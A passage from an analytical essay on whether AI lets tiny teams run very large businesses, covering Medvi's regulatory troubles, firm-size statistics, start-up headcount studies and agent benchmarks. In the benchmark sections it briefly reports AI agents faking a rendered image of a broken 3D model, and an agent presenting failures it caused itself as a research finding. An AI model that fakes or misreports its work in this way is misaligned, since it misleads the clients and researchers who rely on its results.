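AI probably helped Medvi outgrow its rivals. According to Keeler, OpenLoop's marketing guide offers partners website layouts, marketing steps, a prescribing service and a pharmacy, so other storefronts could buy the same package. Gallagher's AI tools let him produce software and advertisements without hiring people for either. Aggressive marketing, some of it apparently deceptive, is another possible explanation.

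### Medvi's invented doctors and the FDA letter

On February 20, 2026, six weeks before the profile appeared, the FDA sent Medvi a warning letter. The agency objected that a Medvi website made the company look like the maker of its drugs and wrongly implied that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. It threatened seizure or a court injunction if Medvi did not fix the violations. Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among about thirty companies that received such letters.

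Gallagher answered in April that an affiliate ran the website, medvi.io, and that his company had "never received a letter from the FDA." Buntz points out that the letter is addressed to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi." Harrison Dupré (2026), in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, adds that when she first reported on medvi.io in 2025, it carried no affiliate disclaimer and gave customers an email address at Medvi's main site. She asked Medvi when an affiliate had taken over the site and got no answer.

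On April 3 Buntz found more than 5,000 active advertisements in a search for Medvi on Meta's platforms, many of them from doctors who apparently did not exist. One called himself "Professor Albust Dongledore," and another gave an address in Montana that does not seem to exist. The number of advertisements fell to about 2,800 after Business Insider asked Gallagher about the profiles. He said that Medvi's policy was to disclose any actor or AI portrayal of a doctor and that it worked to remove affiliates' advertisements that broke the rule. Small print on Medvi's website warned that people in its advertisements might be "actors or AI portraying doctors." Medvi had also invented patients. The Times reported that Medvi's first website showed before-and-after photographs with altered faces and that Gallagher had since replaced them with pictures of real customers, but Harrison Dupré found AI-generated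 pictures still in use.

The Times later added an editor's note about Medvi's legal and regulatory troubles. Harrison Dupré's *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article* quotes the note's main admission, "Our piece should have included that information." The newspaper also added the FDA letter and a pending class action over spam email to the article, but neither concerns the headcount.

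Several lawsuits were open in the spring of 2026. In the spam case, the plaintiff seeks $1,000 for each unlawful email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. If every claim succeeded, the total would be $100 million or more, well above Medvi's reported profit for 2025. In The Offer's case, Gallagher swore that Medvi had the money to pay about $1.06 million in invoices but chose not to. In response, a judge let The Offer attach Gallagher's assets as well as Medvi's.

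Another suit accuses OpenLoop and a pharmacy of selling tirzepatide pills that could not work because digestion destroys the drug. The plaintiff bought them through Medvi, which is not a defendant. Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1* quotes the defendants' reply that the plaintiff wrongly assumes such pills need FDA approval.

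Medvi's whole line of business has since come under pressure. Federal law generally bars pharmacies from copying approved drugs except during shortages, and the FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. Sellers responded by adding ingredients such as vitamin B12, but in April 2026 the FDA said that these mixtures may still count as copies. In June the agency sent 25 more warning letters to telehealth companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). The crackdown was still going on in mid-November, when *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) described experts' serious concerns about telehealth companies built on compounded drugs.

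Nobody can check the $1.8 billion projection until 2026 is over, and Medvi, as a private company, does not have to publish the result. The projection assumed that sales would continue at the pace of a strong start to the year, although regulators were trying to shrink the market. Medvi also depends on a few partners. In January an intruder broke into the systems of OpenLoop, one of the two companies that supply Medvi's doctors, and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients.

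### The one-person billion-dollar company

The Times presented Medvi as fulfilling a well-known prediction by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In early 2024 he spoke of a coming "one-person billion-dollar company, which would've been unimaginable without AI." He had a bet with other technology executives about when it would appear. Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* (2026) reports that Altman told the Times he appeared to have won and would like to meet the founder.

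At a company conference in May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted with 70 to 80 percent confidence that a billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear in 2026. He thought the most likely business was proprietary trading, in which a firm trades with its own money, followed by tools for software developers.

Neither prediction appears to have come true by December 2026. Medvi has two employees but many more workers who are not employees, and the billion dollars was sales it had not yet made. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* is similarly skeptical. Altman and Amodei meant a company's value, and no buyer or investor has valued Medvi. A business with $65 million in profit might well be worth $1 billion if buyers expected the profit to last, but the legal risks make that hard to assume.

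A better-documented sale fell far short. In June 2025 the website company Wix agreed to pay about $80 million for Base44, an app-building tool that Maor Shlomo had started alone about six months earlier. But Base44 had eight employees by then.

Somebody might have met Amodei's condition in secret. A one-person trading firm has no customers to impress and good reason to hide a profitable method, so a lack of news coverage is weak evidence that no such firm exists. An advertised success can also be nearly worthless as evidence. A founder who sells a thousandth of a company to a friend for $1 million has a billion-dollar valuation on paper, as does someone who issues a billion digital tokens and sells one for a dollar. Settling the bet should require a sale to an independent buyer or audited profits, and contractors should count toward the headcount.

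### Assets per employee before capable AI

Krieger, the Anthropic executive who put the question to Amodei, had co-founded Instagram. The company had 13 employees and no revenue when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in April 2012, or about $77 million per employee. Facebook paid partly in shares, which fell before the sale closed, reducing the price to about $715 million.

Facebook's 2014 purchase of WhatsApp valued the company at $345 million for each of its 55 employees. But Facebook's filings show that WhatsApp had only about $10 million in revenue in 2013, or $185,000 per employee, and lost $138 million. A valuation reflects what a buyer expects a company to become, or how much the buyer would lose if a rival got it. WhatsApp's asset was its users, and its staff could not have used either them or the sale price for other purposes.

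Figures per employee can be even larger when they count money managed for others. In 2016 the Wall Street Journal profiled Steve Edmundson, who alone oversaw the investments of Nevada's public employee pension fund, then about $35 billion. He kept nearly all the money in low-cost index funds, which follow the market and were run by outside firms. As with Medvi, suppliers did almost everything, so he could work alone. But he could not spend the money on himself, and his policy was to trade as little as possible.

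Tether issues the largest dollar-backed digital token. Customers exchange dollars for tokens, and Tether invests the dollars, mostly in US government debt. At the end of 2025 it reported about $193 billion in reserves and about $187 billion owed to token holders. An accounting firm confirmed the balances at that date, which is a narrower check than a full audit. Press reports put Tether's staff at roughly 300, so it managed about $640 million per employee, but only the surplus of some $6 billion, or about $20 million per employee, was its own. Tether also reported more than $10 billion in profit for 2025, over $30 million per employee. Much of that profit came from interest on the reserves, so a fall in interest rates would lower the figure even if the staff's capabilities stayed the same.

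Assets per employee depends as much as revenue per employee on which employees are counted. Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that Warren Buffett built, had about $1.15 trillion in assets at the end of 2024. That was $43 billion for each of the 27 people at its head office, and $2.9 million for each of the roughly 392,000 people in the whole group. The head office decides where the money goes, but the railway, insurers and factories that make up much of the group's value need the other employees.

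All these cases come from software, passive investing, token issuance or the ownership of subsidiaries, and none needed AI that could do a professional's work. Very high assets per employee are therefore weak evidence of AI's effect. AI could change the ratio in businesses where assets still need a lot of attention, such as rental housing, small-business loans or factories. Suppose that someone who manages 100 rented homes worth $300,000 each could handle 500 with AI agents. Assets per employee would rise from $30 million to $150 million, perhaps a large change for the industry but still less than a two-hundredth of what Edmundson oversaw alone in 2016. Analysts could see AI's effect more clearly by tracking the ratio among property managers over time, because index funds and token issuers would obscure such a change in a ranking of all businesses.

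AI might also let a few people earn better returns, which would affect their own wealth more than the amount of money they manage does. A small trading firm that turned $50 million of its own money into $5 billion would gain more spending power than an index manager whose clients sent in another $100 billion.

### When the ratios move, and what a false reading costs

Valuations move first because they reflect expectations. Investors may bid up a small AI company years before it has much revenue, just as Facebook paid a high price for WhatsApp. But they also bid up many companies that later fail, and general enthusiasm for AI raises all valuations. Run rates come next, since companies can update them monthly. Booked revenue and audited headcounts take longest. Listed US companies publish them once a year, usually within two or three months of the year's end, so full-year figures for 2026 will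 arrive in early 2027. In Britain, even private companies must disclose their average number of employees, but small ones can keep their revenue out of public filings.

Revenue per employee also lags behind the technology, but analysts could see changes sooner by recording how many people a company has when it first passes $100 million in booked revenue. Salesforce had several hundred employees when it neared that level in 2004, and Lovable had 45 when its run rate reached it. Comparing companies at the same revenue avoids the problem that growing companies add staff, although the figures need adjusting for inflation and for the difference between run rate and booked revenue. To tell whether such companies are becoming common enough to change the economy, analysts would need to track small firms' share of it.

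A company can easily announce an inflated run rate. Lying to investors about it is fraud, as the charges against Nate's founder show, but a company can choose its best month or count a trial subscription as a year's income without clearly lying. Falsifying a listed company's accounts is much harder and riskier, because the figures have to get past the auditor and US law provides for up to 20 years in prison for executives who willfully certify false reports.

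A firm can legally, and usually cheaply, reduce its headcount by moving employees to an agency. For example, a hypothetical firm has $50 million in revenue and 100 employees who earn $80,000 each. Moving 60 of them to an agency that charges 20% more than their pay would cost an extra $960,000 a year. Revenue per employee would rise from $500,000 to $1.25 million, and the firm's accounts would still be accurate. If the higher ratio raises what investors will pay for the firm by more than the extra cost, the move is worthwhile even though nobody works any faster.

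## Small firms' share of the economy

Lovable, Gamma and Medvi are famous because they succeeded. Few people profile the five-person companies that bought the same AI tools and closed within a year, so a list of remarkable companies leaves out the failures. The list can also grow without small groups becoming more capable. Suppose one new company in 100,000 reaches $100 million in revenue with fewer than 50 staff. If founders start 2 million companies a year, 20 will reach that mark. Doubling the number of new companies to 4 million would raise the total to 40 without improving any founder's chances.

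Such companies are also tiny next to a national economy. Medvi's $401 million in sales equals about 0.02 percent of the $1.7 trillion that US businesses without employees took in during 2022. Large companies may also be growing just as fast, as Meta's revenue per employee suggests.

### Output by size of firm

A better measure is the share of output that comes from firms below a fixed headcount, such as 50 employees. Output can mean revenue or value added, which is revenue minus what a firm buys from others. A shop that buys goods for $90 and sells them for $100 has $100 in revenue but $10 in value added. Value added is closer to what a firm's own people and machines produce, but revenue by firm size is often easier to find.

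The invented figures below show an economy in which revenue per employee rises at firms of every size and nobody changes jobs.

| Firm size | Workers | Revenue per employee, before and after | Total revenue, before and after | Share of revenue, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 employees | 50,000 | $100,000, then $140,000 | $5 billion, then $7 billion | 25%, then 20% |
| 50 to 249 | 20,000 | $150,000, then $200,000 | $3 billion, then $4 billion | 15%, then 11% |
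| 250 or more | 60,000 | $200,000, then $400,000 | $12 billion, then $24 billion | 60%, then 69% |

Small firms gain 40 percent per employee but still lose a fifth of their share, because large firms gain 100 percent. Something similar has happened in Britain. *Is everybody concentrating?* (2018), from the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, examined industries in which big firms had gained market share. Revenue per employee had grown faster at those firms than at their smaller rivals, so they expanded with relatively little labor. The think tank also considered whether large firms had outsourced more of their work, which would also raise revenue per employee.

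With a fixed threshold, small firms' share can fall because small firms are doing well. A firm that grows past the threshold, as Lovable did, takes its revenue out of the small class, and so does a firm that is taken over. Analysts can instead keep each firm in the class where it began the period, but this exaggerates small firms' growth, since some firms are small only because they have had a bad year.

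### British and American figures

The British government estimates the number and revenue of private businesses of each size every year. The table compares the Department for Business and Trade's *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025) with an older edition reprinted in Merchant Savvy's *UK Business Statistics 2024*. Merchant Savvy, a commercial website, dates the older figures to 2024, but the business counts match the department's for the start of 2023. The revenue figures leave out finance.

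| Employees | Businesses, start of 2025 | Share of revenue, start of 2023 | Share of revenue, start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None besides the owners | 4.27 million | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 1.15 million | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| 10 to 49 | 220,000 | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| 50 to 249 | 38,000 | 17.0% | 17.2% |
| 250 or more | 8,335 | 47.4% | 48.8% |

The share held by businesses with fewer than 50 employees fell by about 1.5 percentage points. Their revenue grew by 18 percent over the two years, before adjusting for inflation, while revenue at businesses with 250 or more employees grew by 27 percent. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and the data come from before 2025, when few firms yet used AI agents. Still, the decline runs counter to the view that small firms are catching up.

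The same businesses had 47 percent of private-sector jobs in 2025 and 34 percent of revenue. If AI were letting small groups match large organizations, small businesses' share of revenue should rise while their share of jobs stays flat or falls. An ordinary boom in small business would raise both shares.

The number of businesses is much weaker evidence. It rose by 191,000 in the year to the start of 2025. It fell by 104,000 to 5.6 million the following year, according to *UK business population falls by 104,000 as self-employed numbers drop* (Ingham, 2026). Most of the swing came from self-employed people with no staff and no tax registration, whose numbers the government estimates from a household survey. The margin of error on the 2026 total was 109,000 either way, which is larger than the fall.

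The US Small Business Administration estimated that firms with fewer than 500 employees produced 43.5 percent of GDP in 2014, down from 48 percent in 1998. That threshold is far above the size of a small group, but the decline shows how much share small firms would have to regain. *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story* (2026), from the New Jersey development agency Morris County EDC, cites a count of 5.58 million employers below the same threshold in 2023, up from 5.53 million in 2022.

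The U.S. Census Bureau counted 29.8 million businesses without paid employees in 2022. Their receipts totaled $1.7 trillion, an average of $57,000 each, so most are probably side jobs or one-person trades. Morris County EDC's *Recognizing Big Drivers of U.S. Economy* reports 28.5 million such businesses in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, too late to explain the increase.

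New registrations have the same timing problem. US applications for an employer tax number rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to about 5.5 million in 2023, with nearly all of the increase by 2021. In Britain, founders registered 402,000 companies in the first half of 2026, 5.7 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to UKTN's *Over 5.6 million UK businesses in operation, marking new record* (2026). Application software was the most common category, with 28,100 registrations.

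ABC Money's *UK business births rise to 326,000 as deaths fall to 271,000* (2026) reports a different official count, of businesses entering and leaving the tax registers. Births rose from 317,000 in 2024 to 326,000 in 2025. The number of high-growth businesses fell from 14,330 to 13,940, but the Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures that growth by employment. This signpost should include companies that multiply their revenue by ten without hiring, which the ONS measure would miss.

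### Start-ups with smaller teams

Start-ups can reveal a change sooner because they choose their staff from scratch. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. Their main sample was 2,891 companies that went through Y Combinator, a program that funds and coaches young companies, between 2020 and 2024. Of these, 990 labeled themselves AI companies. Kim and Koning matched 2,233 of the companies to workforce records as of January 2025, according to Buteau's *The rise of the AI-native firm*. They then repeated the comparison on US venture-backed companies in the PitchBook database, using a model to predict from each company's description whether it was an AI company. Given one AI company and one other, the model gave the AI company a higher score about 81 percent of the time.

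Y Combinator's AI companies had 13 employees on average and its other companies had 42, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. Most of that gap comes from differences in age and industry. Among comparable companies, the AI ones were 25 percent smaller, and in the broader PitchBook sample they were only 12 percent smaller. Their hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter, and the shares of managers and entry-level workers on their staff were each about 15 percent lower. Their valuations were similar, so a company with a quarter fewer people was worth about a third more per employee.

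Kim and Koning also looked for the source of the difference. AI companies mentioned tools such as Cursor in job advertisements 2.6 times as often as other companies, but companies that mentioned them did not have smaller teams when other factors were held constant. Companies that built AI into what they sold had about ten fewer employees than their peers. In service industries such as healthcare and media, AI companies had about 30 percent of the usual headcount, apparently because the product did work that staff would otherwise do for each customer. Because job advertisements are a crude guide to which tools people use, the study does not rule out an effect from tools.

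These results are modest evidence about power. A company that needs 30 people instead of 40 isn't doing the work of thousands. Investors' enthusiasm for AI may have inflated the valuations, and gave founders a reason to choose the AI label. The comparison is only among start-ups, so it cannot show whether any of them gained on large companies. Kim and Koning present the results as correlations, and founders who choose AI may simply prefer small teams. The gains may not spread widely. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* quotes their finding that employees at these firms are especially likely to be male, to live in Silicon Valley and to have attended elite universities.

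*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about causes. It follows 94,789 US start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and calculates how much of each one's work generative AI could do. If half of a start-up's staff have jobs with an exposure score of 0.6 and the other half have jobs with a score of 0.2, its exposure is 0.4. Start-ups with higher exposure followed a similar path to the others before ChatGPT's release, but began to shrink relative to them within two quarters of it. A fully exposed start-up lost 8 percent of its staff. The average exposure was 0.31, so if the effect is proportional, the average start-up of 11 people lost about 2.5 percent, or a quarter of one person.

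The exposed start-ups were also about 20 percent more likely to reach the top quarter by sales. Venture capital firms made more first investments, but smaller ones. In the markets most exposed to AI, the number of start-ups rose by 6 percent while their average size fell by 4 percent, so total start-up employment barely changed. People therefore seem to have spread across more and smaller companies, as Liang's model predicts, but the shift is small and the study does not cover changes in large firms' revenue.

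More dramatic claims about shrinking teams are hard to trace. AI Productivity's *AI Startups Run 40% Leaner Teams* (2026) says that start-ups at the seed stage, usually their first round of outside funding, averaged 6.4 employees in 2022 and fewer than 3.5 in 2024, and that median headcount at the next stage, Series A, fell from 57 in 2020 to 47. The article credits Laurie Voss but names no dataset, so readers cannot tell which start-ups the numbers cover or whether the sample changed. Seed-stage teams would also shrink if investors now fund companies earlier, as the smaller first investments in Gupta and colleagues' data might suggest, even if building a company took as many people as before. The article also claims that the number of new start-ups has not risen to make up for smaller teams, which conflicts with the 6 percent increase in exposed markets.

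Carta, which manages share ownership records for start-ups, reports that about a third of the new companies on its platform in 2024 had a single founder, up from about a quarter in 2019. This covers only Carta's customers, not a sample of all start-ups. Because a single founder can still hire a hundred people, the figures are also better evidence of who owns new companies than of how many people those companies need.

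### AI use by firm size

Small firms will struggle to catch up if large ones adopt AI faster. The UK government's *UK business data survey 2026*, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, found that large businesses were more likely to report wider use of data and AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of all firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Most firms in that survey are very small, but comparing its 22 percent with McKinsey's 40 percent does not measure the gap between small and large firms, because using AI at all is much easier than scaling agents.

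Adoption rates also favor large firms because a firm counts as a user if even one of its teams uses AI. Suppose every team of ten people has a 10 percent chance of using AI. A ten-person firm then has a 10 percent chance of counting as a user, while a hundred-person firm with ten teams has a 65 percent chance, even though workers at both firms are equally likely to use AI. Asking firms what share of their work involves AI would avoid this problem and would also identify three-person firms that use agents for nearly everything.

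### Delay and distortion

The official series that come out fastest contain the least relevant information. The ONS's *Business demography, quarterly, UK* (2026) came out on October 29, four weeks after the end of the July to September quarter it covers, but it counts business births and deaths, not revenue. Britain's annual count of births and deaths takes more than ten months. The ONS's *UK business; activity, size and location 2026* (2026) sorts businesses by headcount and revenue, and came out six months after the March snapshot of the business register it uses. The business population estimates for the start of 2026 came out ten months later. The ONS's *Trends in UK industry concentration* (2026), which tracks how concentrated each industry's revenue is, came out in October with data to 2025.

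American delays are longer. Monthly figures on applications for employer tax numbers arrive within a couple of weeks, but most applicants never hire anyone. The Census Bureau takes well over a year to count businesses without employees. Revenue by firm size for 2022 appeared only in the spring of 2025, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *2022 SUSB Annual Data Tables by Establishment Industry* (2025). That series includes revenue only for years ending in 2 and 7, so the next revenue figures will cover 2027 and, with the same delay, appear in 2030.

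The slow figures are at least hard to fake. Raising the share of British business revenue held by firms with fewer than 50 employees by one percentage point would mean moving £55 billion. The average business with 250 or more employees has £323 million in revenue and about 1,350 workers, so some 170 of them would each have to split into 28 companies. This would create almost 5,000 companies with their own tax records, and nobody has a reason to do that just to change a statistic.

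Firms also split for other reasons, such as tax relief for small employers, and the Department for Business and Trade includes de-mergers among the additions to its business count. ABC Money reports that the ONS has also warned that more businesses now share a single postcode with many others, which distorts figures for business births, deaths and survival. Raw company counts are even less reliable. UKTN cites an index with 5.66 million active companies, while the department found only 2.1 million trading at the start of 2025. Outsourcing distorts the shares as well, because a firm that moves most of its staff to an agency can drop into a smaller size class without losing revenue.

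Even perfect figures would not reveal a handful of exceptional groups. Ten one-person companies with £500 million in revenue each would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to small firms' share in Britain, far less than the share changed between 2023 and 2025.

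## Share of economic activity run by AI agents

The share of economic activity run by AI agents directly measures AI's part in the work, which statistics on firm size can't show. It is the value added by work that agents run, divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the total value added in an economy in a year. The numerator is harder to define than the denominator because it depends on how much a person can do before the work counts as run by the person rather than the agent.

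### From assistance to an agent-run business

Involvement by agents forms a ladder, shown here for a bookkeeping firm.

| Level | What people do | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Do the task | Suggests or drafts | A clerk asks a chatbot how to classify an expense |
| Delegated | Set the task and check the result | Carries out the task | An agent reconciles one client's account and a clerk reviews it |
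| Supervised | Set goals and handle exceptions | Runs a continuing process | An agent handles every invoice and flags the odd ones |
| Agent-run business | Own the business | Chooses what to sell, sets prices and spends money | An agent finds clients, bills them and pays suppliers |

"Run by agents" describes work at the supervised and agent-run levels. Delegated work is borderline, because an agent does it but a person decides each time whether it is good enough, so analysts should report it separately.

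The unit matters as much as the level. Suppose the bookkeeping firm produces $100,000 of value added in a month, split as follows.

| Work | Tasks | Staff hours | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 450 | $45,000 |
| Assisted | 200 | 300 | $30,000 |
| Delegated | 300 | 40 | $15,000 |
| Supervised | 1,400 | 10 | $10,000 |

In a single month, AI plays some part in 95 percent of this firm's tasks. Agents run the supervised work, which makes up 70 percent of tasks, 10 percent of value added and about 1 percent of staff hours. Including delegated work raises these shares to 85 percent of tasks, 25 percent of value added and 6 percent of staff hours.

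Staff hours are a poor measure of agents' share of economic activity because they fall as agents take over work. Analysts could instead use the hours people would have needed to do the same work, but they would have to estimate those hours. Transactions are easy to count, but an agent can inflate the total by splitting one order into a hundred. Value added allows a comparison with GDP, but it can understate the agents' role. If agents cut the price of bookkeeping by nine-tenths, the value added of bookkeeping falls too, so the agents' share of the economy can stay small even while they keep nearly everyone's books.

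No statistical office appears to publish the share of economic activity run by AI agents. The evidence comes from tests, trials and usage records, each measuring a share of a different total.

### Freelance projects

The best test of delegated work is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It uses 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed, such as an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well, judged by what a reasonable client would accept. Three people judge each project by majority vote, with 94.4 percent agreement (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index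 (RLI)*).

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 10, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November scores come from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, and also appear on the launch page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The runners-up, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent, so the top figure describes only one model. If the 240 projects were a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, far less than the rise since July. The best score has doubled roughly every three months, but that pace cannot last long because two more doublings would take it past 100 percent.

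Part of the rise comes from more generous test conditions. Agents originally had a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July they had $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They also had up to 24 hours and a second agent that criticized the first one's drafts. The published scores do not separate the effect of the better setup from that of the better models.

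Even so, the change matters for anyone who wants to replace freelancers. The 240 projects cost their original buyers $143,991, or about $600 each. An agent that spends its full $150 on every project costs about $950 per acceptable result at a 15.8 percent success rate and about $360 at 41.3 percent. But a small group that delegates its work to agents still needs people who can open the files and recognize bad work. On one project, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had tuned on older models scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent, while human evaluators scored it at 6.25 percent.

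This reading also depends on whether it counts projects or dollars. The median project cost $200, a third of the average, so a few expensive projects account for much of the money. If the roughly 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed had cost $200 each, they would make up 14 percent of the total value. The real share is probably higher, since the Center for AI Safety found in July that agents did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer. Scale Labs also scores agents by dollars earned, which is closer to value added than the automation rate.

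The RLI measures what agents could do, so its score can rise even if nobody uses them. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and projects whose results take months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are also too self-contained for a high score to imply that agents could do a whole job.

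Brand and Burnham work at Epoch AI, a research organization that has since tested agents on its own staff's tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models met 65 percent of the standards an employee would have to meet, and that Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually managed it in one try, and now partly automates that step. A test that drops the tasks agents have mastered will understate how much work they have taken over. In a later round that included Fable 5.2, none of six models met Epoch's standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2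 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Businesses handed to an agent

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent chose products, set prices and ordered stock, while Andon Labs staff filled the shelves. The shop lost money. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to staff who asked. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had largely ended the loss-making weeks. But when the Wall Street Journal tried a similar AI-run vending machine in its newsroom that year, journalists talked the agent into giving stock away.

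Andon Labs also simulates a vending business in a test called Vending-Bench. In the first results, published in 2025, the best model turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, while one human tester reached $844. In some runs, the same model misread a delivery date and never recovered. An average can hide such failures, which matter a great deal to an owner with only one business.

Agents have improved since these trials. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, then proposed prices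 and a marketing plan. If the newsletter met both targets, Mollick would earn $5,000 an hour. That would be strong evidence of what one person can do with agents, but so far the newsletter has only its first issues, proposed prices and a marketing plan, and confirming the income would take many months of sales.

These businesses are so small that their combined value added would round to zero in any national statistic. In the shop trials, people also supplied the money, the premises and often friendly customers. The businesses are still useful as an early test of whether AI agents can reach the top level of the ladder.

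### Usage records and web traffic

AI companies have much larger samples because they hold records of their customers' requests. Anthropic first published such data in February 2025. It classed 57 percent of Claude's use as augmentation, in which Claude works with a person, and 43 percent as automation, in which Claude does the task itself (Axios, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). A later report looked at businesses that build Claude into their own software and found that nearly eight in ten of their interactions were automated (eWeek, *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*).

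Both figures are shares of requests to Claude. If a firm's staff complete 10,000 tasks a month and send 100 of them to Claude, which automates 43, the automated share is 43 percent of the firm's Claude use but 0.43 percent of its tasks. Changes in the figures are also hard to interpret, because a new group of customers can shift the average without anyone working differently.

Anthropic (2026) has since added measures of how much autonomy users give Claude and how often it succeeds, using conversations from November 2025. Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. This conflicts with the RLI result, perhaps because much of Claude's use is coding, where longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI. Anthropic had Claude estimate the success rates by reading the conversations. The RLI's automated judge overrated new models by a factor of two to three, which is a reason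 to treat such estimates cautiously.

Percentages are much higher in studies of exposure, which measure what machines could do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that language models or robots could perform about 80 percent of US job tasks, weighted by working time. Yet robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of tasks, and at past rates of price decline that share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent. So a small group that wants to run warehouses or build houses will need to pay people for a long time.

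Surveys of workers have a better denominator because they include people who never use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of workers. But workers mostly know about their own use of AI, so these surveys can miss an AI process that runs unattended in another department.

Software has the most detailed records. By the end of 2024, AI had helped write about a third of new software functions in the United States, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. The researchers analyzed 30 million contributions in one programming language with a program trained to recognize AI-written code. In nearly all of these cases, people were probably using AI as an assistant, since coding agents were still rare.

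The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes 2.6 million commits (saved sets of changes) a week on the code-sharing platform GitHub. The article puts this at 4.5 percent of public commits, which implies about 58 million public commits a week. It also reports that GitHub processes 275 million commits a week, presumably including those in private projects. Claude Code's public commits are about 1 percent of that larger total, but its private commits are not counted.

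Automated web traffic is the least informative of these records. Imperva, which sells protection against bots, estimated that automated programs produced 51 percent of web traffic in 2024, exceeding human traffic for the first time in a decade. Most of those programs were search crawlers, scrapers and attack tools that predate AI agents. A price-comparison program might load a million pages before anybody buys anything, so the share of traffic is almost useless for estimating the share of economic activity.

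### Anthropic's 26 percent

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, so the figure belongs at the supervised level. It covers only one kind of work at one company, and Anthropic's own models classified which work Claude had led.

Modest rating errors could distort such a figure. If the rating model recognized everything Claude led but also credited it with one in five pieces of work that people led, a true share of 7.5 percent would appear as 26 percent. The same error rate would have produced a reading of at least 20 percent in February, so a constant error cannot explain the rise. A change in the rating model, or in how staff recorded their work, could explain part of it.

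METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and provided an outside check in November. Anthropic staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous AI contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Their account is compatible with the 26 percent if people still guide the work that Claude leads.

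METR also estimated that Anthropic's models are improving almost twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Both numbers could be roughly right, because if people worked 12 times as fast on half of a process and no faster on the rest, the whole process would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

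Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the details could help others speed up.

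### Activity and output

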